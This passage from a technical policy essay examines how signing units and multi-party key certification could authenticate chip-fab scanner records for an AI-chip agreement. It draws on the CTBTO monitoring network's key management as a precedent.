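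Daily summaries would give people less to review. The scanners' own units would still sign every hour. At midnight a computer would combine the day's 7,200 records from 300 scanners into one hash, using the pairwise method of public certificate logs. The parties would sign only that hash and the day's totals. Anyone could later supply 13 other hashes to prove that a particular record was included. Officials could compare 30 sets of totals a month with deliveries of resist or electricity use, and examine a few random records in detail.

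If the parties sign a summary only at midnight, a host that has obtained the scanner's device key has up to 24 hours to rewrite that day's records. The deadline of an hour or two for each record or its hash would close that gap. The daily signatures would then protect earlier records. A thief who stole the device key in June could not insert new records into April, because the other parties would already have signed April's summaries.

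If several parties sign each hour's record inside the fab, the host will find it harder to disown leaked records, an advantage that daily summaries lack. In the earlier example, when an engineer leaked April's true records, the host could blame a thief who had stolen one key. If three units built by different parties had each signed every record, the host would have to explain how someone had stolen all three keys.

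That protection would require 900 signing units for 300 scanners, or 1,200 with a fourth party. Each additional unit would also need the two checks that *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* describes, in which the host checks for leaks of sensitive information and the monitoring party checks that the data are true. Daily summaries would probably be enough for most scanners, with hourly joint signing for the relatively few that could make a large number of AI chips.

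## Several parties certify a key kept inside the machine

A scanner could sign its records alone, using a device key that never leaves its signing unit, and several parties could jointly decide whether to certify that key. They would need to act only when someone installed a unit, renewed its key or suspected a theft. Between those occasions, they would have to rely on the unit to protect the key. If keys lasted five years, a country with 300 scanners would need about 60 routine certificates a year, while the scanners would produce 2.6 million hourly records.

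### The test-ban monitoring network

The closest precedent is the network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), whose stations detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Of the 337 facilities the treaty provides for, 306 had been certified by September 2025 (Sudakov, 2025, *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO*). The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and governments can receive it at their national data centres. Institutions in the host country usually operate the stations, so a government may have to rely on data from a rival's territory.

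Engineers saw early that control of the keys would be a problem. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), from Sandia National Laboratories, advised distributing trust in key management among several parties.

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a system that did this. The paper doesn't name the organisation that ran it, saying only that it monitors the environment worldwide, but it was very probably the CTBTO. The organisation's stations measured atmospheric compounds and vibrations in the earth and oceans, and Crawford was once head of information security at the CTBTO's data centre, according to RSA Conference's *Scott Crawford*. The organisation also bought its certification software from Baltimore Technologies, whose product was UniCert, according to Silicon Republic's *Baltimore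 bags Bangkok contract* (2003). The CTBTO's April 2026 tender to replace its certification system, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services*, lists the transfer of certificates that UniCERT had issued. The identification is an inference, because none of these sources states it outright.

### From a new key to a certificate

The designers' overriding principle was that nobody should carry out a sensitive step alone. A station obtained its certificate as follows.

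1. A team at the station generated the key pair, with observers present.
2. If the team was satisfied with the procedure, it sent the public key to a key management centre in a message that the observers signed with their own keys.
3. Officers at the centre checked these signatures and any other evidence that the observers had really been at the station.
4. If at least *m* of the *n* officers approved, the centre's computer issued a certificate for the station's key.
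5. The data centres took the certificate from a shared directory and used it to check the data the station signed.

The observers told the officers whether the public key came from a sealed device or from somebody's laptop, which the officers could not find out from their desks. A device normally signs its own certificate request, which at least proves that it has the matching private key. Some sensors deep underground could not produce such a request, so the observers obtained the public key from the device and vouched for it. Crawford and Chadwick report that laboratory tests of this method succeeded.

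The CTBTO checks more than the keys before it accepts a station. The treaty's protocol requires the host to let the organisation's technical secretariat inspect the equipment and communication links. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues describe in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations* how the United States prepared for these visits. Sandia tested the signing devices, reviewed the security of their software and carried out a mock inspection before the international team arrived to do its own tests. Some stations also had to run for at least three months before they could be accepted.

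### Why the officers did not share a key

The designers first considered threshold signatures, which are made from shares of one key, but found the method too complicated to use at the stations. They then considered it for the certificates, but the technology was immature. In 1996 the cryptographer Susan Langford had shown that in some schemes of the time, a small group could forge a signature without the others' knowledge, in effect reducing any quorum to two. In other schemes, a dishonest participant could influence the creation of the key and learn all of it.

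Governments' preferences also counted against it. Many states worried about exporting encryption technology, and RSA can encrypt as well as sign. Several preferred DSA, whose keys can in principle only sign and check signatures, but no practical threshold version of DSA existed. The designers briefly considered using different algorithms for the certificates and the data, but expected this to cause other problems.

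They settled on an administrative quorum, in which the certification computer had one ordinary key and its software used that key only after enough officers had approved a request. This protects against a dishonest officer, but probably less well against someone who controls the computer. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar might make the computer issue a certificate that no officer had approved, and the data centres would see nothing unusual. For scanners, each officer could sign the certificate separately. Any government could then count the approvals itself, and no single computer would hold a key that could certify a scanner on its own.

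The choice of DSA is also a poor precedent for scanners, because a signing unit in a fab could leak far more through data hidden in its signatures than a remote seismic station could. A quorum can certify keys for any signature scheme, so negotiators could choose one that allows only one valid signature per record.

### A qualified success

By the time Crawford and Chadwick wrote, a few years after the project began in 1999, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but staff struggled to understand public-key cryptography. Those who understood the system thought it did its job but disliked the extra procedures and computing, while the others tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit.

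Crawford and Chadwick call the result a "qualified success", based on interviews and personal experience because surveys of users were still under way. Crawford had helped to introduce the system, which makes their account of its difficulties more convincing. Later evidence also supports that account. In a 2019 poster, *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues at the CTBTO still described handling keys and certificates as a frequent source of problems when setting up stations.

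A scanner agreement would face some of the same difficulties from the start, with less goodwill. The organisation in the case study attracted people who wanted it to succeed, and Crawford and Chadwick think their motivation helped a lot. A fab's engineers would have little reason to feel the same about a procedure that interrupts production.

### How stations get their certificates today

The Sandia National Laboratories slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) outline a more automated version. A security token at the station generates the key pair, and the operator uploads the public key through a secure website. The international data centre in Vienna and the national data centres each check the signatures on the data. If a signature fails the check, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect explosions.

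In April 2026 the CTBTO held a three-day course in and near Vienna for the people who do this work. According to the CTBTO's announcement, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, they were to learn to generate key pairs and to request, retrieve and install certificates. Participants need a government nomination, sent through diplomatic missions.

Neither the slides nor the course announcement mentions observers. The CTBTO may still send them, or it may have decided that trained operators are good enough for most purposes. They would not be good enough for scanners, because an operator nominated by the host could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and request a certificate for scanner SN-0417, and a website could not detect that the key was made outside the scanner. This is the first of the two April forgeries, except that the host's own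 operator replaces the accomplice.

### Renewing a key and recovering from a breach

Stations in the case study kept their keys for at least five years. The designers had only a preliminary plan for replacing them, based on countersigning. The station would create a new key pair, sign the request for a new certificate with its old key, and keep signing data with the old key until the certificate arrived. A station that could not store both keys would start using the new one immediately, and the data centres would treat its data as suspended until they received the new certificate.

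A station would create a new key only after receiving an order signed by several authorised people, although the software for requiring more than one signature did not yet exist. If somebody gave the order without authority, the station would begin signing with a key that had no certificate. The data centres would detect this at once and suspend the station's data until a team had visited and restored the station.

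Countersigning saves a trip to the station, which is valuable when the sensor is on the seabed. It also lets operators renew keys with nobody at the station. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports a successful test of a command that changed a station's key pair and retrieved the new public key. The instrument maker Güralp supplied a script that automates key generation at unmanned stations, according to its *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010).

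But a countersignature is only as trustworthy as the old key that made it, and a thief who has copied that key can countersign a key of his own. An honest station will eventually make a competing request, which exposes the theft. However, a host that has copied its own scanner's key can suppress the genuine request and keep forging records under the new certificate, so regular renewal would not limit how long the stolen key remains useful. Inspectors can reach a scanner by car, so observers could attend every renewal and treat the countersignature only as supporting evidence.

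After a suspected breach, the old key can no longer be trusted. The officers would suspend it, and observers would inspect the unit and watch a new unit create its own key. The officers would also have to decide which earlier records to keep. If a seal was intact on 3 April and an alarm went off on 12 April, records up to 3 April would normally stand, and those from the next nine days would need other evidence.

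Many alarms would have innocent causes. Test-ban stations have switches that report when someone opens a locked cabinet, and Crawford and Chadwick note that planned maintenance can also trigger alerts. The data centre compares these alerts with published maintenance plans. Vendors could file similar plans for scanners, so that only an unexpected opening led to a suspension. A dishonest host might then wait for a planned visit to tamper with the unit, so inspectors would still have to check the seals afterwards.

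### Installing a signing unit in a scanner

The test-ban sources do not cover chip factories, so this example applies their procedure by inference. Suppose scanner SN-0417 is about to receive its first signing unit. The vendor would send an engineer, since nobody else knows the machine well enough. The host and the inspectorate would each send a representative. If the host refused to admit its main rival, the fourth observer could come from a state the rival trusts.

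1. The four take a unit from a store that none of them can enter alone and check its seals and the hash of its firmware. The host and the inspectorate have already dismantled other units from the same batch.
2. The vendor's engineer connects the unit to the wafer counter. The scanner exposes 25 wafers while the observers count, and they check that the unit also reports 25.
3. The unit creates its device key, using some randomness from the host, and displays the public key. Each observer copies it separately.
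4. Each observer gives the unit a fresh random number to sign. Valid replies show that the unit has the private key, unless a hidden radio is passing the questions to a computer elsewhere, which is one of the things the dismantling should rule out.
5. The observers seal the unit. Each signs a report with the serial numbers of the scanner and unit, the public key, the firmware hash and the seal numbers.
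6. Officers in several capitals compare the reports. If enough of them approve, they sign the certificate and publish it in the log together with the reports.

These reports reveal almost nothing about production, so they can be public even if the scanner's records are secret. Any government could check who had attended.

In the first April forgery, one party with the certification key needed only an ordinary computer. Under this procedure, the forger would need several officers' signatures and reports from four observers about a visit that never took place. However, the officers and observers are only as independent as their employers. If the inspectorate's officer simply accepts whatever the inspectorate's observer reports, a government that has recruited the observer effectively has the officer's signature too. It would be sensible for the officers to question the observers separately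 and ask for evidence such as photographs of the numbered seals.

A party could also obstruct the process by refusing to send an observer, so the agreement would need to let installation go ahead with three of the four parties present after, say, two weeks' notice. The host and the inspectorate should always be among the three. If the host were absent, it would have grounds to reject the certificate. Existing certificates would remain valid during such a dispute, which is a major advantage over joint signing, where a party that refuses to cooperate can hold up new records from every scanner within an hour.

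### When the vendor replaces the unit

If certification requires observers, nobody can justify a second certificate just by claiming that an engineer replaced the signing unit. The engineer can still fit a new unit, but other governments will not accept its records until the observers have seen it. If the old unit works, it can countersign the new unit's public key. Its last record also provides a hash that the new unit can use to continue the chain. If the old unit is dead, the observers should take it away for examination, since someone may have attacked it.

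This arrangement could be slow when a unit fails, because observers from three or four countries might need a week to arrive. In that week SN-0417 could make 23,856 exposures, about 40 percent of its April limit. The fab would not want to stop while it waited, but other governments would be reluctant to accept unsigned figures.

Fitting two units at the first visit would solve most of this. Each would have its own key and certificate, and both would sign every record. If one failed, the other would keep signing while the observers arranged to travel. The signing component need not cost much. Miljanovic and colleagues price one token that the CTBTO adopted at 56 euros, compared with more than 1,000 for its predecessor. A unit that has to withstand attack by a determined state would cost far more than either, but probably still much less than stopping a scanner.

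The CTBTO changed its token because the manufacturer announced in August 2017 that it would stop making the old one, with stock available only until about mid-September. By then the CTBTO also needed a newer signature algorithm, because researchers had found weaknesses in the hash function it had adopted in 1999 and its keys had become too short. A scanner can run for decades, so its signing unit will probably need replacing several times even if nobody attacks it. An agreement should therefore approve at least two makers of units and set a date for retiring each algorithm before it becomes unsafe.

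### Who approves the firmware

A properly witnessed key gives little protection if one party can later change the program that uses it, as in the second April forgery. In the test-ban network, the CTBTO owns the software that collects and signs data at more than 100 stations. In the case study, the designers used open-source code for some components so that others could examine it, and some contractors deposited their confidential code for possible review. None of these accounts describes several governments jointly approving each new version, so requiring a quorum to approve scanner firmware would go further than the published precedent.

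The unit's maker could build the public keys of the host, the vendor, the inspectorate and the rival state permanently into the chip. The unit would then run a new version of its software only if enough of these parties had signed it. Each party would receive the source code, read it and compile it on its own computers. If the build process always turns the same code into the same file, each party can compute the file's hash and confirm that it is signing the program it has read. An accomplice who added a line to multiply wafer counts by 0.56 would have to get it past three other groups of engineers.

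The host and the other side each need a veto over firmware updates, the host because firmware can open hidden channels and the other side because it can falsify counts. Requiring every signature is less dangerous for updates than for hourly records, because if one party refuses to approve an update, the unit keeps running the old version and its records remain valid.

The exception is an urgent repair, which a government exploiting the flaw could block indefinitely. The agreement could require any party that refuses an update to give a written technical reason within 14 days. If it gave none, verifiers would mark records from unrepaired units as doubtful, and everyone would know whose refusal had caused it. The parties might also reduce the need for updates by keeping the program very small. They could build it permanently into the chip and change it only when they replaced the whole unit,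 but any flaw would remain until then.

The vendor updates the scanner's own control software for many reasons unrelated to attestation, and a four-party review of every update would delay ordinary repairs. The vendor could instead publish the hash of each release and declare whether it affects the wafer counter. Only releases that do would need joint approval. This relies on trusting the vendor's declaration, so the unit should ideally have its own wafer sensor at the opening of the machine as a check.

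### One machine instead of many stations

The test-ban network can survive the loss of a station's key because each station's data can be compared with data from the others. Sandia's slides list this comparison as a second safeguard alongside signatures. An explosion shakes the ground in several countries, so a state that wanted to hide a test would have to corrupt data from stations far beyond its borders. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian weapons site near Nyonoksa, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data to Vienna, but seismic and infrasound stations had already recorded the explosion.

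No other station detects the exposures that SN-0417 makes. Other scanners on the same production line, purchases and electricity use offer some comparison, but they are all in the same country and often in the same building. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that their certificates created trust only with the support of the many stations, countries and people already involved. Scanners lack most of that support, so trust depends more on the key than it does in the test-ban network.

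Seismic data are also easy to share. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* gives every member open and equal access to them and leaves the final judgement on any event to governments. Dozens of national laboratories can therefore look for errors. A fab's hourly records, however, might go to only a few verifiers, or stay with the host as hashes until someone asks for them. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, suggest that test-ban inspectors use a signature that only chosen parties can check. Such a signature would make a leaked scanner record less useful to a competitor. But in most such schemes, as with a shared secret key, the chosen party could have produced the signature itself.

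No state with a strong motive to cheat has publicly tested the system either. The nuclear explosions the network has detected since 2006 were North Korean, and North Korea announced them itself. The case for quorum certification therefore rests on evidence that governments can run the procedure for years, but there is no comparable evidence that it would settle a bitter dispute.

If a host extracted the device key from SN-0417, it could forge records alone until the next renewal, up to five years later. One response is to replace the whole unit at each renewal and dismantle the old one to look for tampering. If inspectors chose 60 of a country's 300 scanners at random each year, and the host had altered the units in ten of them, they would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten in the first year. If the host had altered only one, the chance would be 20 percent,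 and some attacks leave no visible damage. The scanners that could make the most AI chips might therefore need more frequent replacement, or several signatures on every record as well.
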